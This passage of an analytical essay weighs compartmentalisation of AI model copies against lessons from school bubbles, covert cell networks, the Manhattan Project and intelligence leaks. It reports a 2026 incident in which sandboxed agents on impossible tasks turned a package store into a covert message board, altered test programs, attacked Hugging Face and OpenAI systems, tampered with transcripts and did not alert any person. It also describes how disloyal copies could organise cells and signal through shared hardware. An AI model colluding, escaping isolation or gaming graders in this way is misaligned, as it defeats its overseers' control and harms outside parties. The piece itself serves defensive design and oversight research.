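| Send the year group home | 10.0% | 6.6 |
| Test the year group daily | 10.7% | 0.32 |
| Send the year group home, and test everyone twice a week | 5.6% | 15 |
| Test the year group daily, and test everyone twice a week | 7.2% | 0.35 |

Without testing or closures, 16.6% would have caught the virus. Daily testing prevented nearly as many infections as closing the bubble, with about a twentieth of the absence. Better detection greatly increased the absence caused by closures, because the school found more cases and each one sent 200 pupils home. An operator who monitors a clan more closely should therefore reconsider what an alarm triggers, or the copies may spend much of their time paused.

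Young and colleagues (2021), in *Daily testing for contacts of individuals with SARS-CoV-2 infection*, later found daily testing no worse than isolation at controlling transmission in English secondary schools and colleges. As *Study-design in pandemics* explains, their trial randomly assigned 201 schools to one policy or the other, and "no worse" meant ruling out a 50% relative increase. Only about 42% of the contacts offered tests took part.

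England dropped bubbles before the next school year. Attendance on 16 September 2021 was 91.9%, compared with 87% a year earlier, according to the Education Hub's *Removal of school ‘bubbles’ cuts disruption* (2021). Vaccination had begun in the meantime, so the policy change may not explain the whole difference.

### Which findings deserve most weight

Most of the evidence on these measures comes from simulations. In *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, Ashcroft, McSwiggan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 97 studies of British measures against COVID-19, 85 of which were modelling studies. They had moderate confidence only in the evidence for testing contacts and releasing those who tested negative, and low confidence in the evidence for school measures. For hospitals, *Effectiveness of infection prevention and control interventions* found no suitably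 designed study of cohorting against COVID-19.

The table ranks the main studies by design, with the strongest first.

| Design | Studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Young and colleagues on daily testing | Compared responses to a case, not sizes of group |
| Before-and-after comparison | Schwaber and colleagues on Israeli hospitals | Several measures began together |
| Observation | Chen and colleagues and Xia and colleagues on care homes, Powell and colleagues on schools | Connected or small groups may differ in other ways |
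| Simulation | Leng and colleagues on schools | Results depend on assumed patterns of contact |

This order reflects how well each design can identify a cause, but the trial, which had the best design, did not address the most useful questions, which are whether bubbles reduced infections and how large they should have been. The best evidence that shared staff carry infection comes from the care homes, and the timing test makes it more convincing than most observational studies. The only evidence on group size comes from simulations and a few small observations. Leng and colleagues found that the effect of smaller bubbles depended on whether pupils in them had fewer contacts or met the same few people more often.

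### Quarantine for copies

An operator can pause a compartment in seconds and restart it an hour later, with none of the harm that two weeks at home does to a child. The cost model can show how much this matters. Let each copy cause *a* false alarms a year, and let each alarm pause its whole compartment for *d* years. With perfect barriers, the best compartment size falls from *b*/(*rc*) to

*b*/(*rc* + *ad*)

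In the earlier example, the best compartment size was 10,000 copies. Suppose each copy also causes a false alarm once in 100 years. If every alarm pauses the compartment for ten days, as English schools did with their bubbles, the best size drops to about 180. It is about 1,500 if the pause lasts a day, and about 8,100 if it lasts an hour. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but they suggest that quick checks after an alarm could allow much larger compartments.

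Copying also makes it easier to stop shared staff from spreading problems between groups. A nurse who washes thoroughly may still carry bacteria to the next ward, but an operator can start a fresh reviewer from a clean file for each compartment and delete it afterwards. As long as the reviewers have no shared memory to write to, they can't carry a bad note from one compartment to the next. Because each reviewer sees only one compartment, it also can't notice that two have the same problem, so the reports need to go to someone who can compare them.

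Quarantine is more reasonable for copies than for pupils because copies are equally susceptible, but it is also less reliable. At least 90% of the pupils Powell and colleagues followed did not catch the virus from the first case, so most of them stayed home unnecessarily. If one copy has accepted a harmful instruction, the other copies that read it probably have too, so pausing the whole compartment is easier to justify. But the other compartments are just as susceptible, so the operator should also search them for whatever set off the failure.

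The operator of a clan could also run the trial that hospitals and schools lacked. It could start 20 identical compartments, give ten of them their own reviewers, let the other ten share reviewers, and plant the same harmless error in one compartment of each set. Repeating this with different errors and compartment sizes would show how much sharing reviewers affects the spread of errors, at least for that model and the errors tested.

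## Need-to-know rules and cell structures

Nurses and pupils usually carry infections between groups by accident. Intelligence services and clandestine groups also have to plan for members who talk under interrogation or change sides.

Intelligence services use need-to-know rules, which let people see a secret only if their current task requires it, whatever their rank. A general may have no right to read a report that a clerk types every week. Clandestine groups organize their members into cells. Each member knows few people outside the cell, and go-betweens carry messages between cells.

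A need-to-know rule limits how much one disloyal member can reveal about the work, while cells limit how many people a captured member can name. Suppose a group of 100 has 20 cells of five, and each cell's leader also knows one go-between. A captured member can name four people, or five if the member is a leader. But if a single go-between serves all 20 leaders, capturing that person can lead the police to everyone. If each go-between serves only two cells, capturing one endangers ten members. However, messages then can't travel beyond each pair of cells.

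For copied minds, need-to-know rules would restrict which files a copy can read, and cells would restrict which copies it can contact. A clandestine group uses cells to hide from the authorities, but a clan's operator is the authority and wants to see into every cell. Models of secret organisations therefore describe both how an operator might divide the copies and how disloyal copies might organise to hide from the operator.

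### Trust makes members easier to find

In *How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2008), sharing information within a criminal organisation builds trust but leaves members more exposed to the police. A member who lets a colleague hold damaging information about them has more to lose by cheating, so others can trust that member more. But if the police catch the colleague, they may learn it too.

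Nasution and Elfida (2013), in *Terrorist Network*, restate the main results. The police find each member directly with some probability, and a captured member may give away everyone they have information about. If capture always has this effect, the best structure depends on how many members are worth linking:

- If trust is worth less than the added risk, nobody should hold information about anyone.
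- If only some members are worth linking, the member whom the police are least likely to find should hold information about those they are most likely to find. The latter are in danger anyway, so the link adds little to their risk.
- If everyone is worth linking, the best structure can mix a hierarchy with pairs who hold information about each other, because somebody also has to hold information about the person at the top.

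Suppose six members each have a 20% chance of direct discovery by the police. If they form three pairs, a member escapes only if the police find neither partner, so the chance of escape is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Alternatively, a boss and a deputy could hold information about each other, and the boss could also hold information about the other four. Each of those four would then have a 51% chance of escape, because discovery of either the boss or the deputy would expose them too, so pairs are safer for them. But if the boss and deputy each have only a 5% chance of direct discovery, the four each have a 72% chance of escape, and the hierarchy is safer for them.

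An operator could similarly give the widest knowledge to copies that read no outside material. The half of the model about trust applies less well to copies. Copies of one mind may trust each other without holding anything over each other, so a disloyal clan might need fewer links than a criminal gang does.

In a later model, *Criminal Network Formation and Optimal Detection Policy*, criminals form networks at least as dense when a capture is certain to expose all of a criminal's contacts as when it exposes only some of them. A likely reason is that further links within a connected group add no risk if one capture already brings down the whole group. This supports letting copies communicate freely inside a compartment and concentrating the restrictions at its boundary.

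### Secrecy and speed in a group of five

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, weighed secrecy against the speed of information. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) sets out their formulas. For a group of *n* members, the speed measure is

*I* = *n*(*n* − 1)/*T*

where *T* adds up the number of steps from every member to every other. If everyone has a direct link to everyone else, *I* is 1. The secrecy measure, *S*, is the share of the group that stays hidden, on average, after the authorities catch one random member and detect each of that member's links with probability *p*. A member with *d* links leaves a share (*n* − 1 − *pd*)/*n* hidden. The best structure is the one with the highest product of *S* and *I*.

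In a star of five, one central member is linked to the other four. Four pairs are one step apart and six are two steps apart, which makes 16 steps, or 32 counting both directions, so *I* is 20/32, or 0.625. The members have 1.6 links each on average, so *S* is (4 − 1.6*p*)/5. The table compares the star with a ring and with a group in which every member is linked to every other.

| Layout | *I* | *S* | Score at *p* = 0.2 | Score at *p* = 0.5 | Score at *p* = 0.8 |
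|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.625 | 0.8 − 0.32*p* | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Ring | 0.667 | 0.8 − 0.40*p* | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Everyone linked | 1 | 0.8 − 0.80*p* | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The fully linked group is best when *p* is below one half, and the star is best when *p* is above one half. Nasution and Elfida give the same switching point for groups of any size.

The star's average does not show its worst case. If the authorities detect every link, catching an outer member exposes two people, but catching the central one exposes all five. Lindelauf and colleagues also considered a version in which members with more links are more likely to be caught, and catching a member exposes all of that member's contacts. The central member of the star then accounts for 38% of captures. The star scores 0.23, the ring 0.27 and the fully linked group zero. In larger groups, the best structures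 in this version are wheels and rings with extra links.

This version suits copied minds better, because a copy that exchanges messages with everyone also receives the most bad messages. Multiplying *S* by *I* is less clearly suitable, because it gives secrecy and speed equal weight. An operator who fears a spreading failure more than a delay should give secrecy more weight.

The review also cites a size limit for fully linked groups. If the authorities detect each link with probability *p*, they will probably discover a group once it has about 1/(2*p*²) members. That is 50 members if *p* is 10% and 200 if it is 5%.

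### How real cells behaved

The Jemaah Islamiyah group that bombed Bali in 2002 roughly fits the theory. According to Nasution and Elfida, the members of its bomb-making team were all linked to one another, as were the members of its support team, and a command team visited both. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* compares the theory with this group and a heroin distribution network in New York, and finds that such structures hold up well when the authorities capture the best-connected members. If disloyal copies organised themselves this way, an operator might achieve little by shutting down a few prominent ones.

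Real cells don't always stay loosely connected, though. The review describes a study of the groups behind five attacks in South East Asia and one in Madrid, all of which became more densely connected as an attack approached. The study suggests that groups that feel safe concentrate on their task rather than on secrecy. Operators may also let connections build up by granting extra access before a deadline and never withdrawing it.

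Independent cells can also develop their own aims. Al-Qaeda encouraged its affiliates to operate independently, and ISIS, which grew out of this network, became one of its strongest rivals. Compartments of copies that learn separately for long enough might likewise develop different aims, even if none is disloyal at first.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the need-to-know rules that General Leslie Groves applied to a workforce of tens of thousands when he ran the American atomic bomb project. Staff could have only the information their jobs required, and they worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The project distributed blueprints in pieces, and manufacturers had to make and assemble equipment in different places.

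In June 1943 Groves and the heads of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories agreed to let the two sites share limited information. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and allowed only data that would help the work at both sites. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, or a chosen group leader visited Chicago.

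Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos more openly, holding a regular colloquium where scientists from different divisions could discuss each other's problems. Groves disliked this but tolerated it. The laboratory was much like a single compartment, with fairly free discussion inside a guarded boundary, but a spy inside could learn a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, passed a substantial part of the bomb's technical secrets to the Soviet Union. He needed many of them for his own work, so it is unclear how much the open meetings added to what he knew.

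Nobody measured how much Groves's rules slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that they had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said scientists had failed to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235 because "the two two's were in a different compartment". This is one participant's estimate of what would have happened under other rules, and Szilard had long opposed Groves's. People less opposed to the rules made milder complaints. Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more people should be exempt from the restrictions.

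The most famous figures come from *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk Feynman gave 30 years after the events. He took over a group of young technicians who ran calculations on punched-card machines. They had finished three problems in nine months without being told what the numbers were for. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, and they then finished nine problems in three months.

That is nine times as fast, but the explanation was not the only change. Feynman had also replaced a supervisor who had stopped paying attention, and the group began running two or three problems at once. Even if running three at once tripled the output, a threefold gain would remain, and the new supervision could account for some of that. A method the technicians invented is better evidence that knowing the purpose helped. They noticed that an error on one card spread to neighbouring cards with each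 cycle, so they recalculated only a small deck of cards around the error. The small deck moved through the machines faster than the full deck, which let them catch up with the error and correct it.

Feynman's account of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge is better evidence of harm, because it doesn't depend on comparing speeds. The army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and was sure the plant would never have that much in one place. It didn't know that a far smaller amount can start a deadly reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons. The plant's staff had never heard of this danger, and the physicists who understood it could not see the plant. Nobody noticed the problem until the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting. The National Park Service also records that Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to help with safety.

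An officer asked Feynman to give the staff only a list of safety rules. Feynman replied that they could not follow the rules reliably without understanding the reasons, and the colonel in charge relented. The engineers then redesigned the plant. An operator who divides copies by task could create the same kind of danger if one compartment handles something that only another knows to be harmful. A copy responsible for the overall result could look for such cases before work starts.

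Soviet agents obtained information from the Manhattan Project's laboratories in Berkeley, Chicago and Los Alamos despite its need-to-know rules, and the project's security staff learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. The rules may have limited what each spy could pass on, but spies could still pass on what their jobs required them to know.

### The 9/11 Commission

The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 examined a larger failure to combine information. According to its 2004 report, the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa. In March it learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The government did not put either man on its watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI began looking for them only then. Both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

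Parts of the FBI held other clues. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix warned that followers of Osama bin Laden might be attending American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a student pilot whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. Nobody connected these facts to the search for the two men.

The commission objected that need-to-know rules assume someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. It also found that FBI staff misunderstood the limits on sharing between intelligence officers and criminal investigators and applied them too strictly. A copy that risks punishment for sharing too much, but not for sharing too little, might likewise withhold information it is allowed to share.

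This evidence is stronger than Szilard's testimony because the commission could compare documents and interviews from many agencies. But the commission did not measure how much sharing would have helped. Its investigators knew which clues had mattered, while analysts in 2001 had to find them among many false ones. The commission said it could not know whether any particular step would have defeated the plotters.

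The commission wanted agencies to write reports that many people could read, with the most sensitive details removed. Readers could then ask for more, and the system would record their requests. Compartments of copies could similarly publish a short description of each lesson, so that others know it exists without receiving the full text.

### Leaks after wider sharing

American agencies shared more information with each other after 2001, and some large leaks followed. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department had made the cables available on a military network so that other agencies could use them. Three years later Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of its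 files. In 2023 the authorities arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician, for posting classified documents in an online chat group.

Wider sharing contributed most clearly to Manning's leak. Snowden and Teixeira had technical jobs, and people who maintain a system may be able to reach documents they have no need to read. An operator who restricts what ordinary copies can see should therefore also check the copies that manage storage and permissions.

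An analyst may need any one of 250,000 cables but hardly ever needs the whole set, so a system can let the analyst open any cable while limiting how many they open. With a limit of 50 a day, collecting all of them would take nearly 14 years. But a thousand copied minds, each with the same limit, could divide the job and finish in five days. The operator would therefore have to set a limit for the whole compartment and watch for many copies requesting different parts of one collection.

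These leaks don't prove that the agencies should have kept the old rules. Leaks are public, while an attack prevented by sharing information may never become known, so nobody can compare the two policies just by counting their results. Fuchs's espionage also shows how much can leak under strict rules.

### Who may know the whole map

Someone has to keep a map of which copies are in which compartment, what channels connect them and where the clean saved files are. Without the map, an operator can't trace a failure or quarantine the compartments it has reached. But anyone who steals or corrupts the map learns where every barrier is, so the person or office that holds it and coordinates the compartments is the largest single risk.

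Groves kept overall control himself. Security officers in 11 branch offices sent reports to a central office, and his assistant for security, who worked in his Washington headquarters, kept him informed. This let him see problems across the project that the separate teams could not. It also left few checks on his own judgement. For example, he cleared Oppenheimer for secret work, although he later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have done so.

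A map can also become less secure when someone copies it for convenience. Feynman recalls that the Los Alamos library kept its secret documents in a vault with armed guards. After the war, the man who decided which documents to declassify got tired of walking there and had every document copied. He kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office, all with the same combination, and Feynman opened them while waiting for him. A copied mind that coordinates compartments might likewise save the map in its own notes to avoid looking it up, and protecting the original would then be of little use.

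The map can be stored away from the coordinator. In *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), one player hides an object in a network, and searching any point also reveals what is at neighbouring points. Suppose there are 20 points. If they form a ring and the object is at a random one, a single search covers three points and finds it 15% of the time. If ten points form a core and each of the other ten hangs from a different core point, a single search finds an object at a random outer point at most 10% of the time. According to the paper, the ring is better when the main concern is keeping the network connected after an attack. The outer points are better for keeping a secret, so an operator might store the map at a point with a single connection and let the coordinator request only the part it needs.

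Another option is to split the map. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among five holders so that any three can reconstruct it but two learn nothing. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least three are disloyal is about 0.12%. The chance of losing the map because three holders are unavailable is the same if each is unavailable 5% of the time. But if all five holders are copies of one model and the same argument would make them all disloyal, the chance that at least three are disloyal rises to 5%. At least three of the holders should therefore be people or copies of unrelated models.

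Like any copy that can see a lot of information, one that reads the whole map of compartments should not have the power to change it. A copy that opens channels needs to know only about the compartments each channel connects.

### Secrets that a copy can guess

Need-to-know rules and cells both rely on people being unable to reveal what nobody has told them. This is less reliable with copies, because a copy can ask itself what it would do in another copy's place. Even people can sometimes guess each other's secrets this way. At Los Alamos, Feynman guessed that a physicist would use a mathematical constant as the combination for his filing cabinets, tried pi without success, and opened the first cabinet with 27-18-28, from the constant *e*.

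Copies should be much better than different people at guessing one another's choices. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, so an outsider who knew the name one of those 18 had chosen could have guessed most of the others'. The names were not secret, but copies might also choose the same hiding places or passwords.

To include such guesses in the five-member example, suppose a captured copy has probability *g* of correctly guessing the secrets of each copy it isn't linked to, and each correct guess counts as an exposure. The star's score then falls from 0.5 − 0.2*p* to 0.5 − 0.2*p* − 0.3*g*. The fully linked group's score doesn't change, because every member is already linked to all the others. When *p* is 0.8, the star loses its advantage once *g* exceeds 0.6, because keeping the copies apart no longer protects enough secrets to make up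 for the slower work.

A copy can probably guess a secret plan that follows from instructions it shares with the others, but not a long random password or the contents of a customer's letter it has never read. An operator should therefore generate passwords and file locations at random rather than let copies choose them. The operator could also estimate *g* before relying on a partition, by asking copies in one compartment to guess what those in another have decided and comparing their answers with the records.

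## Isolated AI agents that found a shared channel in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer meant to isolate it from the others, so in effect every compartment held a single copy. About 1,200 of the agents still found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

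Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation, and a longer OpenAI technical report covers the months before July.

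### A package store becomes a message board

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be completed as instructed, because the flaw doesn't give access to the text. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. One of the few services they could reach was Artifactory, a store from which agents installed software packages. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory does not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see that others were using it before any of them had sent a message. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had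 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had provided the store for software, and its staff had not thought of it as a link between agents. But any service that two compartments can both write to is a possible channel, and so is one that only shows one user what another has downloaded. An operator could avoid these channels by giving each compartment its own read-only copy of the packages it needs, though this would take more storage and slow down updates. It would not have closed every route in July, because the agents also passed some information through outside services.

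More than one of the copies discovered the channel independently. The agent that started the main message board didn't know that other agents had started a smaller one in the same store about five hours earlier. Later, two agents set up personal mailboxes five hours apart, and the investigators think the second had the idea independently.

Most of the agents never used the board. The share that did was 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and 2.4% if it launched 50,000. Some of the rest may have finished their tasks or run out of computing budget first. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if they could reason for longer.

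About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Instances of the research model may have been more likely to join, or OpenAI may just have launched more of them. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how many agents OpenAI launched from each model.

### What the agents gained from each other

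The board let knowledge outlast the agent that had gathered it. Ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent took over the research. Other agents with identical tasks also formed teams and, according to Wijk and colleagues, called them "exact task teams".

The board also gave agents a reason to run experiments that would have been pointless alone. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so it normally learns nothing about how OpenAI grades that work. With the board, an agent could give up its own chance of success and leave the result for others. One agent tried something that might have restarted its test program, and its run ended. Over the next ten minutes, the others worked out what had happened and warned everyone not to repeat it. They all learned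 from the loss of one copy, which is the benefit an operator hopes to get from a large compartment.

Some agents needed persuading. A few acted as recruiters and looked for others with little budget left. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then concluded "Sacrifice rational" and agreed.

A few coordinators handed out much of the work. The agent that had inherited the founder's notes sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues believe that a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-running one, probably could not have achieved some of the group's results. These results included working copies of test programs that the agents had altered to make them solvable.

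The cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent invited objections to a risky plan but waited only about 40 seconds for them. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check the sender. At least 19 agents published keys, but at least one trusted a signature without checking it.

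Communicating on the board also did not correct the mistake behind the whole effort. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But the published description of ExploitGym led them to believe that the grader would read their transcripts and reject text obtained in the wrong way, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day, and the days of work that followed, including the attack, did not improve their scores. As with the false notices that researchers planted in smaller teams, more communication led more agents to share the error without giving them better evidence about it.

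### How one attack drew in hundreds of agents

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The agents hoped to learn more about the grader from private data on Hugging Face. The next morning the same agent found a flaw that let it read files on a Hugging Face server. After a second agent confirmed the flaw, hundreds of others switched to the attack. The share of active board members taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%, out of 533 agents.

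Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the grader or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

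The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they already had a problem that the attack might solve and learned from the board that the attack was working, not because a coordinator told them to.

This combines the two kinds of failure. The impossible tasks were a common cause that led many copies to look for ways to cheat, and what a few of them found then spread through the board. Perfect barriers would have stopped only the spread. On 9 July, for example, two agents separately gained the same unauthorised access to the machines that ran their sandboxes, according to OpenAI.

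Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. Some refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But these doubts seldom changed what the agents did. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought its next step might do unauthorised harm, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

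None of the agents in the transcripts tried to tell a person. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. An operator can fix the second problem by giving every isolated copy a direct way to contact a person. The first is harder to fix, so an operator shouldn't count on the copies involved to report a breach.

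### Why the activity fell

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. They included all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified in the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. Work on the attack then dropped sharply, a day before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

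This is a poor test of removing a network's hubs, because the drop could have other causes. Many ordinary members disappeared along with the coordinators, and the attack had by then produced nothing useful about the grader.

The rest kept trying, and from 13 to 19 July agents worked their way into OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to them. Stopping the agents had left their messages on the board, and a later group rediscovered it and began signing messages as the first group had.

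### What happened when OpenAI closed an earlier channel

The July board was not the first. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the same store since May, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| 13 May | Other agents find such notes and write their own |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board |
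| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the board, but they let the test continue |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the store unavailable |
| 5–6 July | Staff rebuild the store, which erases the messages, and restrict access |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents start new boards in the rebuilt store by a different method |

The new restrictions therefore kept the agents apart for about a day after the tests resumed. The leaders of the response were dealing with a break-in and an outage, not deliberately trying to stop the messages, and OpenAI says they did not realise how significant the board was. They blocked the routes they knew about but left the store itself shared.

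Erasing the messages also could not remove what the research model had learned. It had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become more common as training went on, so training had reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI believes the habit began in legitimate training, where agents worked together through an official tool, and then carried over to tasks where that tool was switched off.

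Restarting a compartment from a saved file may therefore not help. If the tendency to look for other copies is in the weights, every saved file of that model contains it, and a restarted copy may start looking again. The operator would then have to retrain the model or use a different one. OpenAI eventually locked away the weights of the research model and closely related models, and stopped running them.

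### The smaller the compartment, the greater the temptation

The value of sharing in the cost model also roughly measures what a copy could gain by getting around the barrier. With the worked example's invented numbers, a copy that works alone and then joins a board of 1,200 gains about 35% of its output. If two compartments of 10,000 copies connect, each copy gains only 3.5%. Isolated copies therefore have the most to gain from a leak, and the leak rate may rise as compartments shrink. The cost model leaves out this possibility, so it may make very small compartments look safer than they are.

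A board also becomes more attractive to agents as it fills up. The first agent to leave a note had little reason to expect an answer, but one that arrived two days later found tools, notes and hundreds of other agents at work. According to OpenAI, the board let agents preserve their notes, build on each other's discoveries and combine the computing power of separate runs. Copies are likely to be much less tempted by a channel that the operator closes in its first hours than by one left open for a week.

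One way to reduce the temptation is to provide some of the same benefits openly. Isolated copies could receive checked lessons from other compartments, or have a way to report a broken task and stop. Reporting seems safer, because regular exchanges might teach copies to expect help from each other and to look for it when the official channel is closed, which is how OpenAI thinks the trouble started. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop.

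### How unusual the conditions were

The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so on average each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. A clan that does routine work with a clear way to finish or give up might search for a way out far less often.

OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and the test asked them to break into software. Afterwards, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked computer systems outside its task. When the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of that in the research setting. These preliminary experiments measured the behaviour of single agents, so they don't show that the same instructions would still work if hundreds of other agents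 argued for the opposite.

The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board and were active on it during the attack. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for contact with the board, so they provide little evidence about agents that never looked for it. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of all 20,000 agents launched. There is also no comparison group, such as the same agents with solvable tasks, or with impossible tasks and no shared store, so nobody can say how much of the behaviour came from the tasks, the training or the store.

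Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though some of the agents on the board were also Sol. Sol made errors in the analysis that they did not catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also tampered with small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the tampering the investigators found was obvious, but subtler changes would have been harder to find.

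Even so, the July incident is enough to show that copies can turn an ordinary shared store into a channel and use it on a large scale. It doesn't establish how often they would do this in everyday work.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI first removed services that its agents shared. It took Artifactory out of the research environment, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also removed other potentially vulnerable ones. It reviewed each research job before letting it resume. Risky jobs now run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network restrictions, so that if one layer fails, the other should still keep agents from getting out.

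OpenAI also extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitors would have triggered an alert more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it improved those monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

A smaller breach soon tested the new arrangements. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got past the restrictions on a training environment on 20 September. According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), the model was doing an ordinary search task and contacted an outside chatbot when it got stuck. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person responded about three minutes later. But the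 automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to set out structured evidence of safety before continuing any training run of this kind. In October the company stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now practise on stored copies of web pages. This is a one-way channel, since an agent can read the pages but cannot affect the sites they came from.

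OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company then used its strongest models to look for gaps. 机器之心 reports that agents in separate virtual machines, with no network or shared files they could write to, exchanged test messages through hardware and other resources the machines shared. Most of these channels were slow and hard to use. In most of the tests, the researchers had told the agents which channel to try or how to encode a message, so the tests show what agents can do with help rather than what they would choose to do. The tests also suggest that an operator can't reduce the leak rate to zero while compartments share equipment. Putting the compartments that most need separating on different physical machines would help, but it would cost more.

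OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by staff and public release. Isolation is the main protection in the research stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

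These measures suit tests and training, where the agents do not need to learn from each other. A clan that does useful work would lose too much if its operator adopted all of them, though the fast stop would be valuable anywhere. In the first three hours of the July board, agents posted six to seven messages a minute. At that rate, they would send about four messages during a 35-second stop, compared with nearly 1,000 in the two and a half hours that the September run took to stop. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order, and the alert that ended the July incident came 11 days after the first message on the board.
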